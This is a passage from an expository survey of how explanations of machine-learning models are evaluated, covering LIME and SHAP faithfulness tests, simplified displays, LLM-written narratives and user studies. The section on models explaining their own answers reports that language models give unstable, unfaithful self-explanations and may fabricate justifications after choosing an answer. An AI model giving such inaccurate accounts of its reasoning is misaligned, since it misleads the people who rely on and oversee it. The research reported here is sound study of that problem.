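Every other type of explanation in the comparison scored 0%, but this was guaranteed because each contained all the conditions of a rule the model really used, sometimes with extra ones added to hide the model's exact boundary from competitors. LIME reports only how much each condition contributes to the decision, not whether the conditions are enough to produce it. The figures therefore measure how often someone who read LIME's output as a rule would be wrong, which is still useful because a refused applicant could easily read it that way.

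The false positive rate does not measure whether a rule includes irrelevant features or misses approved applicants. In the loan model, one-feature LIME may explain the approval of (1,1,1) by high income. Used as a rule, high income wrongly predicts approval for two of the six kinds of applicant the bank declines, a false positive rate of 33%. Adding low debt to the rule brings the rate to 0%. Adding long employment as well keeps it at 0%, although employment has no effect on the decision and the longer rule misses approved applicants who are new in their jobs.

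Zhong and colleagues left SHAP out because its values don't show how the features combine, so nobody could use them to predict another applicant's result. Most tests of SHAP against a known answer compare importance scores instead, which requires someone to decide what the correct scores are. In the earlier example of a score that rises by 2 points for each year in a job, the exact SHAP values of +4, 0 and −10 all match the answer key if it uses the contribution relative to the average applicant, but none match if it uses the coefficient.

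Researchers know the formula that generated a synthetic dataset, but a model trained on the data may have learned something else. Suppose the data contain two identical debt columns, and the outcome depends on only one of them. A model can use the other column and predict just as well. An accurate explanation will report the column the model uses, but a test based on the original formula will mark it as an error. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of scoring because, when many models perform equally well, comparing all their explanations with one ideal answer obscures the differences in behaviour that the explanations should reveal.

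This makes some benchmark results hard to interpret. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five explanation methods on XAI-Bench, a set of synthetic data sets with known answers. Correlation between features affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. Under high correlation, MAPLE outperformed the methods based on Shapley values, and LIME deteriorated most as the number of features grew. The LIME result fits what other researchers have found. The comparison under high correlation is less conclusive, because marginal and conditional SHAP values differ most there and the definition of the right answer matters most. Alkhonini and Fkih also conclude that a sound test needs several random seeds.

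### Tests across equally good models

Spieker and colleagues checked whether explanations fit the model's own behaviour, which requires no answer key. They trained 85 models on each of two data sets, one of 20,640 records of California house prices with eight features and one of 1,599 red wines with eleven. They kept every model whose average squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for houses, all boosted trees, and 27 for wine, some forests and some boosted trees. Such a group of similarly accurate models is called a Rashomon set.

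The study explained each model's predictions with SHAP and LIME, then shifted individual features by a fixed amount and queried the models again. The table shows how often the explanations failed each of five checks.

| What should happen | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top-ranked feature moves the output more than shifting the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
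| If two models have the same top feature, shifting it moves both outputs in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each responds more to its own than the other model does | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
| Shifting a feature with almost no attribution changes little | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Shifting the top two features moves the output in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

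SHAP and LIME both did better than random attributions. The average correlation between the ranking by attribution and the ranking by actual effect was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on the housing data, and about 0.3 for both on the wine data, compared with about 0 for random attributions.

Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that a failed check doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong. The 14% failure rate on wine concerns pairs of models that share a top feature but respond to it in opposite directions. Exact SHAP values can fail this way. In the earlier example of two models that score people on income alone, income had a SHAP value of +0.18 in both, but a small raise increased one score and reduced the other. The 14% failure rate does show that an applicant may get opposite advice from two models with the same top feature.

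The comparison between SHAP and LIME is also slightly uneven. Shifting a feature by a fixed amount is close to what a LIME coefficient describes, whereas a SHAP value also depends on how far the feature is from its average. This may explain why LIME did better on proportionality for houses.

When models had different top features, the explanations failed the third check about as often as random ones would. Spieker and colleagues suspect that many such differences come from the explanation method rather than the models. On the wine data, LIME named the same top feature for almost every model and case. One feature may dominate, or LIME may be smoothing away differences between the models, but this experiment doesn't show which.

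### Combining the measures

It makes sense to first rule out explanations that don't depend on the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends at least one of two sanity checks from Adebayo and colleagues (2018). One replaces the model's learned parameters with random values, and the other retrains the model on randomised data. If the explanations barely change, they can't support strong claims about how this model works. The fixed random list is perfectly stable but fails these checks. An auditor who can only query the model can't randomise its parameters, but can run the same explanation method on a very different model and see whether the explanations change.

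The same checklist calls for at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, along with any known weaknesses that apply to the data, such as those caused by correlated features. The perturbations should also match the reader's question. For example, if an applicant wants to know what a single change would do, the test should make one change at a time, even if another explanation has lower infidelity over all combinations of changes.

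Using several measures can also help locate the cause of an error. With all eight inputs weighted equally, LIME attributes +0.3 to high income for the applicant (1,0,1). Every run gives the same value, so sampling noise can't be the cause. But removing high income leaves this applicant's score unchanged at 0.3, and LIME's formula has an R² of only 0.71. The straight-line formula has therefore probably averaged over people whose scores depend on income in different ways. More samples won't help, but a narrower kernel or a term that combines income and debt will.

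On the house-price models, the top-ranked feature had a larger effect than the bottom-ranked one in 94% of cases, so an analyst could reasonably use SHAP or LIME to decide which features to investigate first. The same tests give little support for claiming that one feature matters twice as much as another, since proportionality failed in a third of cases for LIME and half for SHAP. The analyst also could not safely drop the lowest-ranked features, because about three in ten of them still affected the prediction or its explanation.

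## What is lost when an explanation is made easier to read

A lender can shorten an explanation by dropping the lowest-ranked features, rounding the numbers, merging related features, replacing the list with a chart or a standard phrase, or asking a language model to rewrite it as a paragraph. Each step removes information, though not always information the reader needs.

### Why a simpler function must be wrong somewhere

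Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that some loss is unavoidable. He measures the complexity of a function by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it. His complexity gap theorem covers any model f and explanation g for which

K(g) < K(f) − c

where c is a constant that depends only on the machine that runs the programs. For at least one input, g and f then give different outputs.

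If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) then could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem applies to the function a model computes, regardless of the size of the file that stores the model. A bank could train a network with a million weights that gives exactly the same scores as the loan model, and the one-line formula would still explain it perfectly. A short explanation of a huge model can therefore be correct. A lender also cannot use the theorem to find out how short an explanation of its own model could be, because no general procedure can calculate K.

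The theorem also does not determine how large the error is or where it occurs. Both vary a lot even among simple formulas for the loan model. Each formula below is the best fit of its kind to the eight scores.

| Formula | Features used | R² | Decisions that match the bank's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.3·I | 1 | 29% | 6 of 8 |
| 0.1 + 0.3·I + 0.2·E | 2 | 42% | 6 of 8 |
| 0.05 + 0.3·I + 0.3·D | 2 | 58% | 8 of 8 |
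| −0.05 + 0.3·I + 0.3·D + 0.2·E | 3 | 71% | 8 of 8 |
| 0.2 + 0.6·I·D | 2 | 87% | 8 of 8 |

The last formula is off by 0.1 on every applicant's score but gets every decision right. It fits better than the formula above it, with one fewer feature, because it combines income and debt the way the model does. How much an explanation loses therefore depends on how it combines features as well as how many it uses.

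Rao assumes rather than proves that K corresponds to the mental effort of understanding a function. A pseudo-random number generator takes only a few lines of code, but nobody can predict its output by reading them. Conversely, many readers will find "the bank requires both high income and low debt, so a high income does not make up for a high debt" clearer because it repeats itself. LIME's complexity term has the same limitation, since it measures the number of coefficients and not the effort of reading them.

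### Covering fewer cases

An explanation can be both simple and accurate if it covers only some of the inputs. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) use "coverage" to mean the range of inputs an explanation applies to. They trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Using inputs drawn from circles of various sizes around one point, they then imitated the network with logistic regression, which can only divide the points with a straight line. As the circle shrank, the line generally matched the network better, although it was no more complex.

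The explanation also changed. The first feature's coefficient was positive with the largest circle and negative with smaller ones. Someone who saw only one of these surrogates would not know that the sign depended on the size of the region.

Rao proves in general that, for a given limit on a formula's complexity, the lowest achievable worst-case error near a case is never higher than the lowest achievable over all inputs, because a formula that is accurate everywhere is also accurate nearby. The proof does not establish how much lower the error near a case will be.

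An explanation that covers only a narrow set of cases can leave out what the reader wants to know. For applicants with high debt, the loan model reduces to 0.1 + 0.2·E. This formula has one feature and is exact for the applicant with high income, high debt and long employment, (1,0,1). But it can't show that paying off debt would lead to approval, because it doesn't cover applicants with low debt. Poyiadzi and colleagues also doubt that an accurate explanation of a very small region would be very useful. They suggest letting people vary the region and watch the explanation change, which is more informative than a single chart but takes more work to read.

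### Measured trade-offs

Adding features does not always make a surrogate more faithful. In *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, White (2026) studied classifiers that can give one case several labels, such as several moods for a piece of music. He fitted surrogates of different sizes and used AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) to measure how well each one's scores matched the classifier's decisions. On the music data, decision trees reached 0.858 with about three features per label but fell to 0.764 with about 20. On yeast gene data, they peaked at 0.828 with about six features and fell to 0.741 with about 50.

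In these cases the shorter tree was both easier to read and more faithful. White attributes the deeper trees' loss of faithfulness to overfitting, meaning that they learn quirks of the cases used to fit them. Fitting a surrogate to the model's outputs on many extra cases, as TREPAN does, might avoid this, so the result may not apply to trees grown that way.

White's own method, FLEX, fits linear formulas for all the labels together. Its fidelity rose with every added feature and ended between 0.964 and 0.995 on four of the five data sets. However, he scored FLEX on the same cases he fitted it to and the trees on new ones, which favours FLEX. The steady rise might not hold on new cases. On the fifth data set, about proteins, a tree with a single feature per label reached a fidelity of at least 0.993.

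Since the best length varies so much, a developer could offer people several explanations to choose from. In *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) search for decision trees that are Pareto-optimal, which means that no other tree is better in accuracy or explainability without being worse in the other. The three-feature loan formula fails this test if we measure explainability by the number of features, because 0.2 + 0.6·I·D uses fewer features and is more accurate. Someone who finds products harder to read than sums might prefer a different measure, and the method requires the user to supply one.

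Comparing every possible tree takes too long for large problems, so Joshi and colleagues use a fast search to propose trees and a logic solver to check that no slightly better tree exists. On several benchmarks, their results were close to those of a method that guarantees the optimum.

Readability also has several parts, and improving some of them reduces faithfulness more than improving others. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) explain an AI's estimate of a house price by starting from a similar house. They change its attributes step by step until it matches the house in question, and show how the AI's price changes along the way. They tested penalties for four things that could make these steps hard to follow, and measured faithfulness by the gap between the explanation's estimate and the AI's.

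| What the penalty discourages | Effect on readability | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Changing many attributes in one step | Fewer adjustments, with little further gain from a strong penalty | Fell |
| Changing the same attribute more than once | Fewer adjustments | Fell, and dropped sharply under a strong penalty |
| Reversing direction | Almost no change | Fell |
| Taking steps of uneven size | Much more even steps with a mild penalty, little gain after that | Fell |

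Mild penalties for uneven steps and repeated changes were a reasonable trade-off. The penalty for reversals had no benefit, perhaps because prices in the housing data already only rose or only fell as most attributes increased. The tests covered only house prices, so the losses may differ on other data.

In an experiment with 330 people who estimated house prices or salaries, those who saw the step-by-step explanations, the most faithful version, made smaller errors than those who saw simpler versions, including one with straight-line adjustments from LIME. They did not find the explanations significantly easier to use. Hiding detail behind a button can make a page easier to read without deleting anything. In an earlier study with 25 students, some called the full table overwhelming, but they typically kept the steps collapsed and were glad to have them available.

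### From a full attribution to what the user sees

Software for SHAP can produce a value for every feature, but applicants rarely see the whole list. For the applicant (1,0,1), who scores 0.3 against an average of 0.35, the usual ways of shortening it have these effects:

| Display | What the applicant sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full attribution | Income +0.075, debt −0.225, employment +0.10 | Nothing from the attribution |
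| Largest value only | Debt −0.225 | Positive contributions of 0.175 |
| One decimal place | Income +0.1, debt −0.2, employment +0.1 | The total of −0.05 and the order of income and employment |
| Grouped features | Finances −0.15, employment +0.10 | The opposite directions of income and debt |
| Reason code | "Debt too high" | All the numbers and everything favourable |

If the applicant sees only the value for debt and subtracts it from the average, they get 0.125, far below the real score. An extra bar for "all other features, +0.175" would fix the total, although such a bar can be close to zero when it combines large values that cancel out. The shortened version still works very well as advice, because lowering debt alone would raise this applicant's score to 0.9.

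The same cut fails for the applicant (0,0,1), whose SHAP values are −0.075 for income, −0.075 for debt and +0.10 for employment. Employment has the largest value, so this declined applicant would see only a reason that counted in their favour. How much a cut removes also depends on the version of SHAP, since Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that some versions concentrate the credit on fewer features than others.

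Rounding makes the three values add up to zero, as if the applicant had an average score. It also makes income and employment look equally important. Showing them as equal could be an improvement if the lender used only 100 background rows, because the order of the two features then partly depends on which rows the software happened to draw.

Grouping income and debt under finances keeps the total, but it gives applicants (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (0,0,1) the same explanation, −0.15 for finances and +0.10 for employment. The first could get approval by lowering debt and the second by raising income, while the third would have to do both.

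Charts differ in what they leave out. A waterfall chart starts at the average score and adds each feature's SHAP value in turn until it reaches the applicant's score, so it shows the baseline SHAP compares the applicant with. A plain bar chart of the same values omits that baseline. A global bar chart usually shows the average size of each feature's SHAP values and ignores their signs. For the loan model, the bars would be 0.15 for income, 0.15 for debt and 0.10 for employment, even though employment counts for more than income for the applicant (1,0,1).

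Reason codes are short standard phrases that lenders use to state the main reasons for a refusal. With the numbers gone, the applicant has only the choice and order of the reasons to go on. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines how the ranking in such a notice depends on the reference the applicant is compared with. Take the applicant with none of the three advantages, (0,0,0):

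| Comparison | Low income | High debt | Short employment | First reason on the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.075 | −0.075 | −0.10 | Short employment |
| Approved applicants | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.10 | Low income or high debt |

Both rankings follow from exact SHAP values. But employment never changes the bank's decision, so a notice based on the first comparison would mislead the applicant about what to change. The paper gives reasons to tie the reference to the approval standard in this setting. That would rank income and debt highest here, but if the notice had room for only one reason, the lender would have to choose between them arbitrarily. Even if the notice listed both, the lender would need to add that the applicant has to improve both.

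### Text written by a language model

A language model can turn a table of SHAP values into a few paragraphs of prose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Martens and colleagues in which general users found such text more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. The users' understanding of the predictive model's reasoning also tended to improve greatly.

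*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) tested whether it helps to give the language model more context, such as descriptions of the features and the purpose of the prediction. Five laypeople and two doctors rated, from 1 to 5, how understandable they found explanations of a model that predicts liver disease.

| Explanation | Laypeople | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart only | 1.55 | 3.25 |
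| Chart with generic text | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| Chart with text written from added context | 3.28 | 4.20 |

Laypeople gained a lot, but seven people are too few to estimate the gain reliably, and the ratings measure only how well people felt they understood. The doctors gained less and preferred concise text to elaborate text.

In the study, GPT, which wrote the text, sometimes confused the symbols for the average prediction and the patient's own prediction, so Dwiyanti and colleagues added definitions to its instructions. In a sample explanation, GPT wrote that one patient's high level of a liver enzyme might be due to alcohol use. This is medically plausible, but nothing in the SHAP values supports it. A reader can't tell which parts of the text come from the SHAP values and which GPT added.

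Researchers can partly automate the search for such errors. In *How good is my story?* (2024), a second language model extracts the rank and sign that the text gives each feature, and the researchers compare these with the SHAP values. In a first test, the method flagged every text written from deliberately scrambled values. It then flagged 8 of 60 ordinary texts. Seven of these contained errors or were too ambiguous to interpret, and the eighth was a false alarm.

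How often the text is wrong depends on the language model. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, education and employment. Each model received the person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values. Some of the texts contained false statements.

Particular feature values led language models to misstate SHAP explanations in plausible ways. For instance, if SHAP counted long employment against an applicant, a language model might still write that it helped, because long employment usually does. Some of these values are more common in certain social groups, so some groups received less faithful explanations than others. Using a more faithful language model removed these gaps.

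Van den Bulck and colleagues found that the language models gave less explanation to some groups, or described them more negatively, when told about protected attributes such as sex or race, which the predictive models had not used. Withholding the attributes mostly solved this problem but did not correct the false statements.

A system can also correct errors before anyone sees the text. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one program extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the text, a fixed rule compares them with the SHAP table, and a language model writes instructions for correcting any mismatch. If the text leaves out a feature's value, the program can record a blank.

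These checks compare the text with the SHAP values but don't compare those values with the model. "Your high income slightly improved your score" would pass for the applicant (1,0,1), because income has a SHAP value of +0.075. Yet this applicant would have had the same score, 0.3, with a low income.

Omissions should be measured separately. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system that writes explanations for clinicians, reports that the system's text covered 94% of the SHAP attribution. The text scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, compared with 0.558 for the SHAP values. Using absolute SHAP values, text about the applicant (1,0,1) that mentioned only debt would cover 56% of the attribution, and adding employment would raise this to 81%. Coverage does not show whether the text gets the directions right, so the signs should be checked as well.

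Relying on readers to notice errors would be risky. In a master's thesis, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026), eight people rated explanations of 100 decisions about whether a post was hate speech. Adding SHAP values to the language model's instructions raised the perceived faithfulness of its explanations by about 0.17 on a five-point scale, but the ratings had almost no correlation with the thesis's measure of actual faithfulness. That measure is questionable because it relies on words that human annotators had marked as reasons, which may not be the words the classifier used. More worryingly, when the classification was wrong, people's trust was still 96–98% of what it was when the classification was right.

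Marusich and colleagues found something similar in a much larger experiment with 320 people. Text explanations made people follow a language model's predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong.

### Models that explain their own answers

If a language model makes the prediction itself, the easiest way to get an explanation is to ask it for its reasons, but the model then writes without a SHAP table to keep the text accurate. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri and colleagues (2025) found that, on financial data, language models' own accounts of which features mattered differed from the models' SHAP values.

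Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, compared the two approaches on the task of deciding whether two records, such as product listings, describe the same thing. They tested three language models on ten data sets, wording the request in several ways. The models either scored the parts of each record by importance or proposed changes that would reverse their answer. The proposed changes are easy to check because anyone can make them and ask the model again.

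The models' own explanations were fluent and needed almost no extra computation, but they were often unstable and only weakly faithful. The features a model listed as important often didn't match the changes it predicted would reverse its answer, and better prompts did not fully solve these problems. Faithfulness was sometimes lower when the answer was wrong. Teofili and colleagues suggest that the models may choose an answer first and then fabricate a justification, but the experiment did not establish the cause.

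Post-hoc methods that altered the records and queried the model again were substantially more reliable, but needed far more computation. A hybrid called Ellmer uses the model's own explanation to choose which alterations to test. Its explanations were about as good as those of the post-hoc methods, with as little as a tenth of the computation.

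## What people understand and decide with these explanations

A program can check whether a text reports SHAP values correctly, but finding out whether people understand them takes an experiment with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had phrases suggesting human testing in their title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation method on people. (An article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work, gives the number as 126.)

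The true share is probably higher. The search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", so it would have missed papers like Baer and colleagues', whose abstract uses only "user study". Suh and colleagues also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about one in five of which had tested their methods on users. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found 52 publications with user studies of saliency maps alone, which are heatmaps of the parts of an input that matter most. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers with user studies. These reviews selected papers in different ways, so their results can't be combined into a single figure, but tests on people are clearly the exception.

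Many of the tests are also weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable. Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies had no baseline or no placebo explanation. A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no information about the model. Without one, researchers can't tell whether people benefited from the information in the explanation or looked harder at a case because it came with a chart.

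### Reading the charts

Even data scientists often misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists census data, a model that predicts income, an explanation tool and a short tutorial. Five used SHAP, and the other six used plots of an additive model's curve for each feature. The researchers had planted several common problems in the data and asked questions that should have led participants to them.

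| Problem | What participants faced | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | A question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to debug from | A request to improve the model after seeing 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |
| Badly filled gaps | Age set to 38 for a tenth of high earners, so predictions jump at 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
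| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours cut into four broad ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate job types | 1 of 11 |

People can suspect that 1994 data are out of date without seeing a chart. The last four problems were errors in the data that participants had to find with the tool's help, and most participants missed them. Kaur and colleagues had no group working without a tool, so we can't tell whether the charts helped a little or not at all.

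A follow-up survey included 197 data scientists. Across the research, few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Participants tended to favour deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious about it, and even when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsensical ones. More experienced participants were less likely to do this. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available.

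People also over-trusted and misused the plots of an additive model, which show the exact curves the model uses, so unfaithful explanations can't be the whole cause. According to Kaur et al. (2024), several later studies with both practitioners and lay users support this.

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME and SHAP directly. Its results cover 46 people with technical backgrounds, most of them new to explanation methods. Of these, 24 saw LIME charts and 22 saw SHAP charts. The charts explained a neural network that classifies Boston homes as low, medium or high priced. In a trial run, people had relied on their existing beliefs about features such as crime rates instead of reading the chart, so the researchers renamed the five features F1 to F5.

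After studying explanations of the predictions for three homes, participants answered questions about how each feature would affect the prediction for two new homes. They gained 2 points for a right answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. The average score was 13.7 with SHAP and 11.4 with LIME, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Jalali and colleagues conclude that the two methods are equally comprehensible, but an experiment of this size could miss a real difference.

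SHAP users scored 8.18 on a home that the network classified confidently and 5.55 on one closer to the boundary between two classes. LIME users scored 5.42 and 6.0, respectively. This may mean that SHAP charts are harder to read for borderline cases, which are often the ones people most want explained. But the comparison used only one home of each kind, so another difference between them may explain the gap.

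Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. Jalali and colleagues asked 20 of them which of the two homes had been harder, and 15 chose the first, often because they had got used to the charts by the second. None of those 15 answered the questions about the second home correctly.

Some of the confusion came from SHAP's charts, which changed scale from case to case, so features with small contributions could still get long bars. In the loan model, applicant (1,0,1) has high income, high debt and long employment. The SHAP value for this applicant's debt is −0.225 when the background is all applicants and −0.60 when it is approved applicants. If the software stretches the longest bar to fill each chart, these two bars look the same.

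LIME's bins confused users. One chart might show "F1 below 0.26" as the reason for a low price and the next might show "F1 between 0.26 and 0.36", which participants thought was inconsistent. A fixed scale would help SHAP users and a note explaining the bins would help LIME users, without changing the calculations.

In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues asked legal experts to imagine working for a bank that uses a model to grant or refuse credit. The experts saw three types of explanation: SHAP values, similar applicants with the opposite outcome, and if-then rules. Nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. They found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and they did not agree that any of the three complied with European data protection law.

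These experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would let customers exercise their rights, such as the right to contest an automated decision. That takes more than reading a bar correctly. Someone refused by the loan model can correctly read "high debt: −0.225" and still not know that the bank requires low debt from everyone it approves. The study had too few experts to show how widely lawyers share the objections it identified, and it did not test bank customers, who would receive the explanations.

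### Predicting the model's output

Forward simulation tests whether people can use an explanation to predict a model's output, but a careless test reveals that output. LIME's display, for example, includes the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by explaining one set of cases and testing people on another. They also balanced cases that the model got right and wrong, so people could not succeed just by knowing the true answer.

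The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. Then they saw the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted again. In another test, they saw a case with an explanation and predicted what the model would do if the case were changed.

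With census data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points from an average of 71%, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 20 points. With film reviews, the gain was 1 point from an average of 63%, and the interval ran from −9 to 11.

The result for census data is encouraging but not conclusive. Participants saw the 16 cases twice, which might have helped them even without an explanation, although people who used the other methods also saw them twice and improved less. Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two kinds of data, and only this one of the ten results was statistically significant (p = 0.014). If no method had any effect, at least one of ten independent comparisons would still give a p-value this low about 13% of the time.

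People's ratings of an explanation did not indicate how much it helped them. A display that combined LIME with three other methods received some of the best ratings but did not clearly improve people's predictions.

Participants in Jalali and colleagues' study also struggled to predict the model's output. For two homes that the network misclassified, LIME users predicted its answer correctly 42% of the time and SHAP users 34%, compared with 33% for random guessing among three price classes. SHAP users often recognised a home's true price class but did not realise that the network would get it wrong.

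Baer and colleagues tested how accurate an explanation has to be before people can learn from it. Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw line graphs with 200 points each. A simulated AI assigned a graph to class A if it contained a particular peak and to class B if it contained a particular valley. Random ups and downs of similar size made the relevant one hard to find, so a heatmap highlighted its location. The heatmap did not show whether to look for a peak or a valley, so participants had to work that out. They made 20 practice predictions, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then 20 test predictions without feedback.

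The experiment had four groups. One group saw highlighting centred on the correct stretch of 30 points. For the other three, the researchers moved the highlighting sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the correct stretch. The 70% group's highlighting was shifted by 9 points on a 200-point graph.

| Overlap with the correct stretch | Participants | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
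|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Compared with fully correct highlighting, accuracy was about 15 points lower at 70% correctness and 17 points lower at 55%. At 85%, accuracy was 6.6 points lower, but the result was inconclusive because the 95% interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues therefore could not rule out a loss of 10 points, or two extra mistakes in 20 predictions, which they had treated as large enough to matter.

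Accuracy was almost the same at 70% and 55%, which they interpret as a sign of a threshold below which worse explanations cause little further loss. But guessing would give 50% accuracy, so accuracy had almost no room to fall below its level at 70%. A steady decline that stops at chance would produce much the same numbers.

Some participants worked out how to predict the AI and others never did, a split the averages don't show. Even with fully correct highlighting, fewer than half (23 of 51) got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, and many of the rest did little better than chance. Only 12 of the 23 who did well could name the pattern the AI used. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 predictions right. Worse explanations therefore mainly reduced the number of people who succeeded.

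Many people who could not predict the AI still felt that they understood it. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how it worked, compared with 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55%. These ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when explanations were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but mostly did not when explanations were only partly correct. Users may therefore tell a developer that an explanation is clear when it is misleading.

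The experiment used no trained model and no SHAP or LIME output, because the researchers needed to control exactly how wrong each explanation was. SHAP and LIME make other kinds of mistakes, such as ranking employment above income, or assigning importance to a high income that made no difference. An overlap of 85% is therefore not comparable to a surrogate's fidelity of 85%. The experiment also had no group without highlighting, so the poor results at 70% and 55% could mean either that the shifted highlighting was useless or that it drew people away from the right place.

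### Making decisions

Being able to predict a model's output does not necessarily help people decide when to follow it. Kaur and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it easier to predict the output of models with few features but were no more or less willing to follow them. Showing people too much of a model's workings could also overload them with information and lead them to follow its mistakes.

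The most realistic tests involve professionals doing their own work. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Belém and colleagues had three fraud analysts review transactions scored by the model in a fraud prevention system. They compared LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method designed for tree-based models, and measured how quickly and accurately the analysts decided. The researchers had to adjust LIME's settings first because of its randomness, but the other two methods worked with their defaults. Half of the cases were fraudulent, a far higher share than analysts normally see.

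*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a follow-up that compared the same three methods with the transaction data alone, the data plus the model's score, and explanations from a makeshift method that served as a kind of placebo. It too had only three analysts, so one analyst's habits can affect the result as much as the explanations do.

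Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 37 participants and 3,735 case reviews. Five participants were professional fraud analysts, and about half of all participants rated their knowledge of machine learning as high. The cases came from five data sets covering pregnancy risk, two kinds of credit, income and card fraud. For each case, participants saw the raw data and the model's score. In most reviews, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values with short reason codes. They chose "risk" or "no risk", then rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

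The charts used eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in absent features. Participants did not know which version they were seeing, and some reviews had no explanation, for comparison. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. The accuracy and confidence ratios compare each version with showing no explanation, and the clarity ratios compare it with the average explanation.

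| How SHAP fills in absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values within a range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered cases with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
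| Real cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that explanations have no effect. The version with the highest accuracy figure, 1.19, has a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. For someone who is right 75% of the time without an explanation, that interval corresponds to being right between 71% and 84% of the time with one.

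Three versions clearly raised confidence: average values, conditional, and altered cases with a different outcome. An odds ratio of 1.58 means that someone who felt strongly confident in half of their decisions would feel that way in about 61%. The bars in these experiments came from a network trained to imitate SHAP, and the network was least accurate for the conditional and altered-case versions. Its top feature matched that of a long KernelSHAP run in 63% of cases for the conditional version and 53% for the altered-case version, compared with 90% for the version that used zeros. People can evidently gain confidence from a chart that often ranks the wrong feature first.

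The versions that scored best on the standard metrics were not the ones people found clear. Filling in zeros gave the best score on the deletion test but the worst rating for clarity. Using real cases with outputs in a chosen range gave the best insertion score and concentrated the credit on the fewest features, yet participants often called it confusing. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues analysed individual cases and found that no metric was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated the credit on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the common assumption that shorter explanations are easier to use.

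### Confidence and over-reliance

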